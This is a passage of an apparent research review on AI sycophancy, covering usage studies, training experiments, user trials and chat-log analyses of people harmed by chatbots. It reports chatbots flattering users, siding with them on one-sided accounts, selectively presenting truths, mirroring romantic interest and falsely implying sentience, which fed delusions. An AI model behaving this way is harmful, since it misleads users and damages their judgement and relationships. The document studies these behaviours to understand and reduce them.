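In ordinary use, sycophancy is less common than in these tests. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026. In about 38,000 of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automatic classifier checked these for signs that Claude had been sycophantic, such as praise out of proportion to an idea's merit or an unwillingness to push back.

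Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations. The rate was 25% when people asked about their relationships with partners and other people in their lives, and 38% when they asked about spirituality. Relationship questions were far more common, so they accounted for the largest number of sycophantic conversations. Claude often agreed that someone else was in the wrong after hearing only the user's account, and confirming the sister's plot would be the same mistake.

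Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations where users objected to what it had said, compared with 9% where they didn't. Users objected in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% in other areas. People may object more on subjects where Claude is already more sycophantic, so the difference in sycophancy alone can't show that objections made Claude give in. Together with the experiments by Tang and colleagues, though, it makes that explanation fairly likely.

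The classifier was a version of Claude, and it could have missed flattery that a person would notice. Anthropic checked only a small part of the classifier's judgements by hand. The researchers also did not measure how attached users were to Claude.

### Training a model to disagree

Anthropic used the findings to train its next models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers identified the ways users push back, such as criticising Claude's first assessment or giving a lot of one-sided detail, and built artificial conversations about relationships around them. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against the company's written principles for Claude's behaviour.

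The researchers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic. They gave each new model part of a conversation to continue as if the earlier replies were its own. This is a hard test because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have said already. On relationship questions, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was also less sycophantic on other subjects.

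The comparison can't show that the new training caused the whole improvement, because many other things changed between the two models and Anthropic had no version of Opus 4.7 without the relationship training to compare. The choice of conversations may also have favoured Opus 4.7. If some of them were Opus 4.6's own failures, Opus 4.6 would look worse on them than on a fresh sample. The halving applies only to these difficult conversations, not to everyday use.

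### Can training separate warmth from agreement?

A model could become less sycophantic just by becoming colder, which would be a poor result for a grieving user. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, therefore scored sycophancy and coldness separately. They tested eight models from 2026 in conversations where a simulated user put moderate pressure on the AI over five messages. A reply counted as cold if it ignored or distorted the feelings the user had shared, or overrode the user's choices.

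With an ordinary prompt, the eight models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the conversations that tested for sycophancy. Most were rarely cold, but Grok 4.6, the least sycophantic, was cold in 26% of the conversations that tested for coldness. The researchers then told the models to put accuracy first in one prompt, and to be both accurate and proportionately warm in another.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophantic | Gemini 3.8 Flash: cold | GPT-6 Astra: sycophantic | GPT-6 Astra: cold |
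|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | Under 2% | 8.2% | Under 1% |

The accuracy prompt nearly eliminated sycophancy in both models but made them much colder. The balanced prompt removed more than half of the sycophancy without reducing warmth, and it had a similar effect on the other two models tested. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned it by hand to do well on their own test, so it may work less well elsewhere. Even so, the result shows that these models can be considerate while giving in less often than they do by default.

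Training has had some success as well. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to be warm about emotional problems and firm when users were wrong, its share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7% to 9.6%, though about 90% of its answers were still sycophantic. It also became slightly more empathetic on the measure used for the other models. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 is markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but that its replies are slightly more often too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

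Developers as a whole may already be making models warmer without making them more sycophantic. Relationship-seeking behaviour rose from year to year among the 100 models scored for the British trial, but *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found no substantial trend towards more agreement or flattery in newer models. The two studies used different measures and different sets of models, so together they provide only weak evidence for this.

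Training can probably separate warmth from agreement to a large extent, but no published method has separated them completely. A stronger test would be to train two versions of a current model to be equally warm, reward only one for disagreeing when the user is wrong, and compare them over months of conversation with the same people.

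## What validation does to users, in one conversation and over weeks

Most experiments on validation use people who started talking to the AI minutes earlier and have no bond with it, so attachment can't explain how its agreement affects them. These experiments estimate b1 in the moderation formula, the effect of validation on someone unattached. A bond makes validation harder to resist only if validation has a larger effect on attached users than on unattached ones.

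### How much more AI models agree than people do

In the version of their study that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested how often 11 AI models endorse what users have done or plan to do. The models included GPT-5, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7. The researchers gave them 3,027 requests for advice, 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts such as forging a supervisor's signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had judged that the poster behaved badly in every case.

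On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, which appears to mean a gap of 49 percentage points, not a ratio. People endorsed the action in 39% of the requests for advice, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The models also sided with 51% of the Reddit posters and endorsed 47% of the potentially harmful acts. The average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49. On the Reddit posts, the models ranged from 18% for Gemini to 79% for Qwen, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

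These rates exclude replies that took no clear side, which were most of the replies to the requests for advice. The typical model had only 885 replies that counted. A model could therefore score high even if it usually offered suggestions and seldom passed judgement. The human comparison came mainly from strangers on Reddit, and a friend might have been kinder. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, their reply to a letter in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues accept that any single human baseline is imperfect and that people close to the user might answer differently.

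Users may not notice this kind of agreement, because the models rarely tell them outright that they are right. An article from Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had deceived their girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model excused the lie in language that sounds like analysis, calling the behaviour "unconventional" and attributing it to "a genuine desire" to understand the relationship.

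### What one exchange does

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit users. In the third, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either reasonable or unreasonable.

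Afterwards, participants rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change. The table shows how much higher or lower these ratings were with a sycophantic AI, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
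| Imagined conflict, with a reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Own conflict, discussed in a live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest when people discussed their own lives, perhaps because they already had firm views about what had happened. Validation also made people less likely to apologise or admit fault in letters to the other person in the dispute. After a reply that disagreed with them, 75% of participants did so, compared with 50% after a sycophantic one. Sycophantic replies were less likely to consider the other person's point of view, which may partly explain this. In the sister's case, such a reply would leave out that she may just be busy paying the bills.

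The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from each. Some participants may have become surer because the AI agreed with them, and others less sure because it criticised them. Cheng and colleagues didn't include a neutral condition because they found that people often took neutral replies as approval.

### A reply that sounds like a close friend

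One of the experiments also tested whether validation works better when it sounds friendly. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "I'm here for you" but the same content. The friendly tone made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the conflict, and it didn't strengthen the effect of sycophancy on either.

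This is evidence that a friendly tone doesn't by itself make validation more persuasive. It is weak evidence about attachment, because participants had no history with the AI and the conflict wasn't their own. Warmth may still matter because training models to be warm can make them validate users more often.

Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't protect them either. They trusted it less and rated it lower in quality than a reply supposedly written by a person, but it influenced them about as much. Sycophancy had a larger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective, both on their belief in being right (by 0.72 points) and on their willingness to repair the conflict (by 0.52). The researchers measured this perception but didn't control it, so people may have called a reply objective because they already agreed with it. If the perception does matter, an attached user might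 discount the AI's agreement if they see it as a loyal ally, or trust it more if they see it as a fair judge that knows the whole story.

### Sycophantic advice compared with no advice

Without the AI, a user might have had no advice at all. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann compared decisions made with and without AI advice. They used about 1,500 American adults and 30 tasks from economics and related fields, such as investing money, forecasting a company's earnings, and deciding how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI for about three minutes or went straight to their decision.

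The AI was clearly sycophantic, as 62% of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, its advice brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together, probably in part because the other 38% of considerations were new to them. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the advice to push people further apart. On tasks with a correct answer, the advice also made people slightly more accurate.

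When the researchers instructed the AI to be more sycophantic, choices converged less but still didn't move further apart than they did without advice. Ordinary sycophantic advice was better than none for these decisions. The result may not carry over to a quarrel with a sister. Investing money rarely involves blaming someone, and a participant has little pride at stake in a forecast. A user who describes a family quarrel also controls most of what the AI knows about it, so the AI has fewer independent facts to offer.

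### Three weeks of validation

Users who confide in an AI usually do so more than once. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people, including a three-week trial. The researchers compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without agreeing or disagreeing. This shows the effect of validation more clearly than a comparison with a disapproving AI would. A second step removed any validating language from the neutral AI's replies, so it was probably less supportive than the assistants people normally use.

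They first asked 228 people what they wanted when seeking advice. People wanted understanding and reassurance much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but wanted information about equally from both. Another 391 people then discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs. Those who used the sycophantic AI rated it higher for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for recognising their strengths (0.73) than the others rated theirs, but not for information. So the sycophantic AI was better at providing what people said they wanted from friends and family.

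In the trial, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, a challenging AI that questioned their views, or no AI. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations where the user's plan might be unwise, so that agreeing with it could do harm.

People who used the sycophantic AI felt more understood from the start than those who used the neutral AI, and this feeling grew faster, even though neither AI remembered earlier conversations. They also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice. This is the trial's closest measure of an acceptance rate, but it's imperfect because if someone already plans to end a friendship and the AI approves, a strong intention to follow the advice may only reflect the original plan. People who used the sycophantic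 AI were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one.

The table shows other differences between the sycophantic and neutral groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference with the sycophantic AI | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for close others over the AI as advisers | Smaller by 0.19 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | Lower by 0.20 | Yes |
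| Time spent with other people | Lower by 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Lower by 0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | Higher by 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Higher by 0.06 | No |

By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. Their satisfaction with their social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. If scores follow bell curves, about 58% of the neutral group were more satisfied than the average person in the sycophantic group. The difference is small, and the researchers had planned satisfaction as an exploratory measure, so the finding needs to be replicated.

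The results for humility and self-image suggest that three weeks of validation doesn't make people arrogant. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI didn't make them blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral AI did, or consider that person's perspective less. Cheng and colleagues found large effects on how right people felt, but their comparison group had been told they were wrong, so some of the difference may have come from the criticism. The two studies also measured different things, since people can feel sure of their own conduct without blaming anyone else more.

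### Validation as a cause of attachment

If validation makes people feel understood, it can create the attachment that supposedly makes further validation harder to resist. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that validation leads to attachment, and repeated attachment leads to dependency. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026), a user with low self-esteem similarly reports getting "hooked on the false sense of validation and love" that a chatbot offered.

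The three-week trial provides stronger evidence because researchers randomly assigned who received validation. It shows that validation can strengthen one sign of attachment, feeling understood, within weeks. The published results don't include distress at separation or whether people came to see the AI as a friend, so they don't show that validation produces full attachment. Validation also draws people back to an AI. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were 13% more willing to return to the sycophantic AI than to the disapproving one.

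Many people also choose validation when they can compare it with alternatives. Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try three unlabelled AIs for three turns each, then pick one to continue with. Most (54.6%) chose the sycophantic AI over the neutral and challenging ones. They tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say their choice gave the most useful advice.

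Validation may also weaken a user's ties to the people who would correct them. In another of the five studies, 592 people discussed a personal situation with an AI and then thought about raising it with a partner, friend or relative. After talking to the sycophantic AI, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand (0.18 standard deviations) and felt more strongly that they had already talked about the situation enough (0.26). In the sister's case, a friend might ask what the sister has done, but a user who has already talked it over with a sympathetic AI may never bring it up with the friend.

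So far this is a risk rather than an established result. People in the trial spent as much time with others as before, and nobody checked whether they were corrected less. If the process continues over months, though, validation and attachment would reinforce each other, as the user confides more in the AI and hears fewer objections from other people. The trial gives no sign that this is limited to isolated people, since its main effects were no stronger among those with weaker social networks. Nor were they stronger among people who were more agreeable or had more trust in AI advice beforehand.

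To test whether attachment changes the effect of validation, researchers need to measure attachment first and then randomly assign the validation. If they measure attachment only after months of validation, they can't tell which came first. Adjusting for attachment measured that late could also hide part of validation's effect, because validation may work partly by strengthening attachment.

### Are people less satisfied with an accurate AI?

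A more accurate AI could be a remedy, but people may like it less. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The baseline had no special instructions. They told an "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and hold its position unless the user offered evidence or a good reason. They told a softly sycophantic version to look for merit in the user's view and disagree very gently, and a strongly sycophantic one to agree even at the expense of the facts.

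All four versions answered 53% to 54% of ordinary knowledge questions correctly, but they differed when a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer. The researchers also had 200 people discuss three policies with one of the versions: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics.

| Version | Correct answers under pressure | Discussions in which people changed their opinion | Discussions in which people became less confident |
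|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 36.1% | 13.9% |
| Baseline | 59.6% | 37.7% | 3.6% |
| Softly sycophantic | 44.7% | 35.7% | 7.0% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 38.9% | 9.7% |

People rated the objective version lower than the other three for respect and satisfaction. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic version. They also trusted it less than the baseline (3.73 compared with 4.26). But they changed their opinions about equally often with all four versions. The objective version seemed more likely than the baseline to reduce people's confidence, though this finding was less certain after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes tested.

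Another 198 people used one of the versions for feedback on two emails, a complaint about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Their final drafts were about equally good whichever version they had used. These emails may have been too easy for better feedback to make a noticeable difference.

The results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy figures came from automated tests that participants never saw, and questions about a four-day week have no agreed correct answer. Naveed and Fain also didn't separate disagreement from tone, so the objective version may have lost approval because it was blunt. People also seem to want only a limited amount of sycophancy. Neither sycophantic version did significantly better than the baseline, and people in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment found an especially sycophantic AI less useful and less enjoyable. Ordinary assistants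 may already agree about as much as most users like.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

A user doesn't have to be vain or lonely for agreement to mislead them. Suppose, in an invented example, that you think there is a 30% chance that your sister is after the inheritance. You tell an AI, and it agrees. How far your belief should move depends on how much likelier the AI is to agree if the belief is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on evidence, can be written with odds:

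new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if true / chance of agreement if false)

A 30% chance of being right means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If you think the AI is twice as likely to agree when you are right as when you are wrong, each agreement doubles the odds. After three agreements they are 0.43 × 2 × 2 × 2, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

| How much likelier you think agreement is if the belief is true | At the start | After one agreement | After two | After three |
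|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Twice as likely | 30% | 46% | 63% | 77% |
| Four times as likely | 30% | 63% | 87% | 96% |

If the AI would agree whatever your sister had done, its agreement isn't evidence, and you should stay at 30%. The arithmetic in the other rows is sound, but the assumption about the AI is wrong. The calculation also treats the three agreements as separate evidence. If the AI only repeats itself after hearing the same story again, you should count its agreement once, which takes you to 46% or 63%.

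Attachment could change the ratio you assume. If you feel the AI knows you and your family well, you may take its agreement as a sign of good judgement and assume a ratio of four instead of two. The same agreement would then move you further, which is what "harder to resist" means. Attachment could also have the opposite effect if you come to know the AI's habits well enough to discount them.

Batista and Griffiths (2026) proved in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that when an AI picks examples that fit users' own theories, and users take these as fair samples of the world, the users' beliefs on average get no closer to the truth. An individual user who keeps receiving such examples still becomes more and more confident.

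In one experiment, 557 people had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "increases by two". Seeing 8, 10, 12 seems to confirm that guess, whereas 2, 8, 14 would show that it's wrong. When ordinary GPT-5.1 supplied new examples, 5.9% of people found the rule and confidence rose by 5 points out of 100. When the examples were random even numbers, 29.5% found it and confidence fell by 57 points. The confidence figure is less reliable, because more people in the random group left before giving a final rating. People did no worse with an AI told to praise their thinking than with ordinary GPT-5.1 (11.8% found the rule), which suggests that the choice of examples mattered more than flattery.

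### Belief spirals in ideal reasoners

A single user's belief can also affect the evidence they see next. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a user who follows Bayes' rule perfectly. The user starts out 50% confident in a false claim. In each round, the user voices an opinion, which is more likely to favor the claim the more they believe it. The chatbot looks at two facts, each with a 40% chance of supporting the claim, and reports something to the user, who updates their belief and speaks again.

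An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. In a sycophantic reply, the chatbot instead reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if that is made up. The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0% to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim.

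Users almost never became sure of the false claim when the chatbot was impartial. This outcome became significantly more common when just 10% of replies were sycophantic. When all of them were, half the users became sure of it, because everything that followed depended on the opinion they happened to voice first. A chatbot that made things up at random also misled some users, but fewer than a sycophantic one did.

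Requiring the chatbot to tell the truth helped without solving the problem, because it could still choose which truth to tell. When a user voices the false claim, the chance that at least one of the two facts supports it is

1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64

A truthful but sycophantic reply supports the false claim 64% of the time, compared with 40% for an impartial one. An AI that mentions the sister's slow replies but not the bills she has paid would mislead in the same way.

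The researchers then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to estimate how often. Such users did much better, but they still spiralled more often than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies were sycophantic. When the share was higher, they spotted the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. Moderate sycophancy can therefore be harder to guard against than extreme sycophancy. For these informed users, a chatbot that selected which truths to share was more dangerous than one that made things up, probably because selection leaves fewer signs of bias.

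The model shows that sycophancy can cause a spiral even when the user's reasoning has no flaw. It can't show how often real people spiral, because its numbers are largely arbitrary and its user has no friends, other sources or feelings about the chatbot. The experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann suggests that many people do discount an AI's usual level of agreement, at least on impersonal decisions. Weekly users of AI were pulled away from their first leaning more than occasional users were, which fits the idea that people learn to correct for an AI's tendency to agree.

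Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people talk to a sycophantic AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner throughout the conversation warning that the AI might validate them even when they were wrong. A second version of the banner added that this could harm their relationships and wellbeing. Both warnings made people trust the AI less and see it as less objective, but neither significantly reduced how right they felt or increased their willingness to repair the conflict. The results don't rule out a small benefit, with a reduction of up to about 0.2 standard deviations in how right people felt. The warnings also didn't significantly change how understood, validated and cared for people felt.

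## Whether attachment makes users accept more of what the AI says

Few studies measure both how attached people are to an AI and whether they accept what it tells them, so most evidence on whether attachment makes validation harder to resist is indirect.

### Why a bond might lower resistance

People tend to be more easily persuaded by someone they like. One proposed reason is that they think of fewer objections while they listen. Researchers have applied the same idea to parasocial relationships, the one-sided bonds that people form with celebrities or television characters. A viewer who feels they know a character may not want to argue with the character, or may not notice that an episode is meant to persuade. Unlike a television character, an AI can also answer the user's objections as soon as they are raised.

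If a stranger told the user that the sister was after the money, the user might wonder how the stranger could know. They may not wonder this if the claim comes from an AI they have told the whole story.

Sharma and colleagues suggest that attached users also put pleasing the AI ahead of their own interests. They might think of an objection and keep it to themselves, as Rennie's clients did with their counsellors. This might only change what users tell the AI, whereas counterarguing less would change what they believe. Researchers can't tell which has happened if they ask users in front of the AI whether they agree with it.

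Experiments on warm chatbots give these ideas only mixed support. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes an earlier study in which warmth made people see less risk in a chatbot but did not make them more willing to accept it. In another study it describes, people more readily forgave the errors of a chatbot that seemed human.

In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan (2026) had an AI argue against expert recommendations to 407 people, in a fictional scenario about which they had no prior opinions. Yazan varied how warm the AI was and whether it tailored its argument to the user. People who trusted the AI more were more persuaded by it and relied on it more, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by raising trust. The cues that changed how far people were persuaded had no detectable effect on how much they relied on the AI. However, participants had only just met the AI, as in Cheng and colleagues'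 test of a friendly tone.

### Five days of advice from the same AI

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer trial that Google DeepMind ran. For five days in a row, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day asking an AI for advice about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three versions of the AI. One had no information about them, one had summaries of their earlier conversations, and one had a profile based on a questionnaire they filled in beforehand.

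After each session, participants rated how close they felt to the AI and how ready they were to take its advice. Both ratings rose over the five days, but so did most of the other ratings. The table shows the rise per session in standard deviations, where one standard deviation is how much a person's ratings normally vary around their own trend.

| Rating | Rise per session |
|---|---|
| Closeness to the AI | 0.19 |
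| Competence of the AI | 0.15 |
| Usefulness of the AI | 0.12 |
| Depth and intimacy of the conversation | 0.12 |
| Readiness to take its advice | 0.08 |

Average closeness and advice uptake rose together from day to day, but this doesn't show that closeness made people take more advice, because both also rose with time in the trial. Someone who tries Monday's suggestion and finds that it works has a good reason to take Wednesday's, and may also feel closer to the AI. People may also have learned to ask better questions. To separate these explanations, the trial would have needed a group who talked to an equally useful AI for five days without growing close to it.

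Comparisons between the three versions are more informative because the researchers assigned participants to them at random. Participants clearly noticed when the AI was personalised, but personalisation didn't make them feel closer to it. On the first day, the two personalised groups felt about as close to the AI as the group without personalisation, but were less ready to take its advice, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The AI had no earlier conversations to draw on that day, so the instruction to personalise its replies may have been enough to make people less receptive. The group with the questionnaire profile then caught up, because its readiness to take advice rose faster than that of the group without personalisation, while closeness rose at about the same rate in both. Readiness to take advice can therefore change without a matching change in closeness, though closeness may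 still be one of several influences on it.

After the last session, participants did a task that tested whether they would accept bad suggestions. The AI proposed unusual uses for a household item, some of them impossible, and participants believed that their bonus depended partly on submitting plausible uses. All three groups accepted about the same number of impossible suggestions. Participants whose AI remembered earlier conversations accepted slightly more of the plausible suggestions (0.17 standard deviations), but this result was exploratory and the researchers did not correct it for the number of tests they ran.

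The task is weak evidence about the effect of closeness, because the three groups were equally close to their AI. Participants also did it only once, so it can't show whether they accepted more bad suggestions as they grew closer. Few people have a personal reason to want an impossible use for a household item to work, whereas a user may badly want to be right about their sister.

The daily ratings could support a better analysis. Researchers could follow each person from one session to the next, much as others have done with the therapeutic alliance:

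U(next) = b0 + b1·C(now) + b2·U(now)

U is readiness to take advice and C is closeness, both measured against the person's own average after removing the general rise over the week. If b1 were above zero, people who felt closer to the AI than usual on Tuesday would be readier to take its advice on Wednesday than their earlier ratings predicted. Akbulut and colleagues recommend this type of analysis for studying how closeness relates to what people disclose. The estimate would be rough because each person has only five sessions.

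### Signs of acceptance in 1.5 million conversations

The best evidence from ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A version of Claude rated each relevant conversation for attachment on a four-level scale.

| Level of attachment | What the conversation shows |
|---|---|
| None | The user treats the AI as a means of getting tasks done |
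| Mild | The user enjoys a pleasant routine with the AI, but their self-worth doesn't depend on it |
| Moderate | A strong bond takes the place of human relationships ("you understand me better than anyone") |
| Severe | The user's identity is bound up with the AI ("I don't know who I am without you") |

Severe attachment appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations, but less often than severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, which appeared in roughly 1 in 300. When attachment was moderate or severe, users most often treated the AI as a substitute therapist, and next most often as a romantic partner. Most were attached to the AI itself rather than to a character they had created with it.

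The study's measure of potential harm is somewhat like the validation rate in the harm formula. The acceptance rate is somewhat like the share of conversations with at least moderate potential for harm that also had signs of actual harm, meaning signs that the user had adopted a false belief or acted against their own values.

Among conversations that already had the potential for harm, the share with signs of acceptance rose with each level of user attachment. Attachment and treating the AI as an authority were more strongly associated with acceptance than reliance and vulnerability were. Because the comparison covers only potentially harmful conversations, it favours the idea that attached users resist less.

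However, attached users may be more likely to tell the AI what they did. A transcript shows that someone acted on harmful validation only if they mention it in the same conversation. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10% of both attached and unattached users act on harmful validation, and half of the attached users who do so tell the AI, but only a tenth of the unattached ones do. The transcripts will then show 5% of attached users and 1% of unattached users acting on it, a fivefold difference that comes entirely from reporting.

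Visible signs of acceptance were rare enough for such a bias to matter. In about 1 in 2,100 conversations, the researchers found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in about 1 in 5,600, signs that users had taken an action they didn't really endorse. The researchers consider these figures a likely lower bound.

The same version of Claude also judged attachment and acceptance from the same text, so the two ratings are not independent. A message such as "you're the only one who sees what she's doing to me" could count towards both. A reply that merely fails to question a suspicion and one that declares a conspiracy "CONFIRMED" can both have at least moderate potential for harm, so attached users may also have received stronger validation than unattached users.

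As in a survey, users' vulnerability could explain part of the association, and accepting what the AI says could lead to attachment. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't establish which came first.

Users' ratings suggest that many don't notice when they have been misled. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, approval was above average even when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. It was well below average when users had acted against their own values, and these users often expressed regret. The ratings weren't limited to attached users, so they don't show that attached users in particular approve of being misled.

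### People who came to harm

Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied the chat logs of 19 people who believed, or whose families believed, that chatbots had harmed them. All 19 people's logs showed delusional thinking. The researchers used an AI classifier to sort the 391,562 messages using 28 codes. Most of the conversations with an identifiable model were with GPT-4o.

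More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic by the study's definition. That definition is broad because it includes summarising what the user said to show understanding, which the chatbots did in 36.3% of their messages. More worryingly, 37.5% of the chatbots' messages attributed great significance to the user or the user's ideas.

Every user expressed friendly affection for the chatbot, and at least 15 expressed romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to falsely claim or imply that it was sentient. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side.

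But users themselves were about 0.4 times as likely as usual to express a delusion just after a romantic message. This counts against the simple idea that each display of affection makes the user more deluded. It doesn't show that affection protects people, because a user who is flirting may just be talking about something other than their delusions.

One case resembles the process that worries researchers. A user discussing AI sentience cited articles and accounts from people they knew as evidence against it. The chatbot dismissed the evidence and persuaded the user that they were in danger because they had discovered something others had worked hard to suppress. The user already believed that the chatbot was being "tormented". Concern for the chatbot may have made its warnings more convincing, but the belief that it was conscious could have had the same effect without any affection.

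The study has no comparison group, so it can't show that the bonds contributed to the delusions. Several of these people exchanged tens of thousands of messages with a chatbot. If nearly everyone who talks to a chatbot that much grows fond of it, researchers would expect to find a bond in all 19 cases even if the bonds had no effect. To find out, they would need logs from equally heavy users who came to no harm.

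Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used the logs of 19 people from the same research project to study whether chatbots influenced users' beliefs or only echoed them. They built a statistical model that uses all the previous messages to predict whether the next one will endorse a delusion. The model fitted much better when it included an effect of the chatbot's messages on the user's later ones.

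Mehta and colleagues found that users had a stronger immediate influence on the chatbot than it had on them, but the users' influence faded faster. After about two further turns, the chatbot's influence was larger. This suggests that users took in some of what the chatbot told them, but it doesn't prove it, because something outside the conversation, such as a sleepless night, could affect what a user brings up and how the chatbot responds for several messages in a row. The model didn't include the bond between user and chatbot. The researchers could add it by testing whether a delusional message from the chatbot predicts the user's next messages better when the two have recently exchanged affection.

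Companionship played a smaller role in a larger set of cases. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) examined 185 reports of harm, about half of them from people who knew the user. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot (20.0%), barely ahead of creativity or leisure (19.5%) and emotional support (18.4%). Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports involved delusions, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those.

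People can grow attached to an AI they first used for something else, so the 20% may understate how many were attached. The researchers also couldn't verify the reports, which came from people who chose to describe harm to a support group. The same group supplied many of the chat logs for the study of 19 users, so some people may appear in both the reports and the logs.

### Following advice without a bond

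Many people take an AI's advice after a single conversation. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) describes a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 British participants talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, as did 59.5% of the comparison group.

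People hardly form a bond with an AI in 20 minutes, so attachment can't be necessary for them to act on what it tells them. Attachment also can't add much to the rate at which people follow advice like this. Even if every attached user followed it, the rate would rise by only 24 percentage points, from 76% to 100%.

Most of this advice was probably worth following, though. An automatic filter screened out potentially harmful advice before participants saw it, and it rarely had to replace anything. People who follow sensible advice about sleep haven't failed to resist harmful validation. Unattached users could accept harmful validation much less often than they follow advice like this, which would leave more room for attachment to raise the rate. Participants also reported their own behavior, and some may have counted things they would have done anyway. Many reported following advice even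 from a chat about hobbies, which suggests that it took little for them to say yes.

Participants didn't become much more careful when more was at stake. More than 60% of those given advice that an AI classifier rated as high-stakes said they had followed it. The AI's overall sycophancy had no clear relation to whether people followed its advice. The researchers later split sycophancy into parts and found that people more often followed advice from conversations with more flattery and validation seeking. They had not planned this analysis, so it needs to be repeated.

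Giving the AI personal information about participants raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. An AI that someone talks to every night also learns a lot about them, which can make its advice fit them better even if they don't grow fonder of it. If attached users accept more advice, part of the reason could therefore be that the advice is better informed. To measure the effect of attachment alone, researchers have to hold constant what the AI knows about users.

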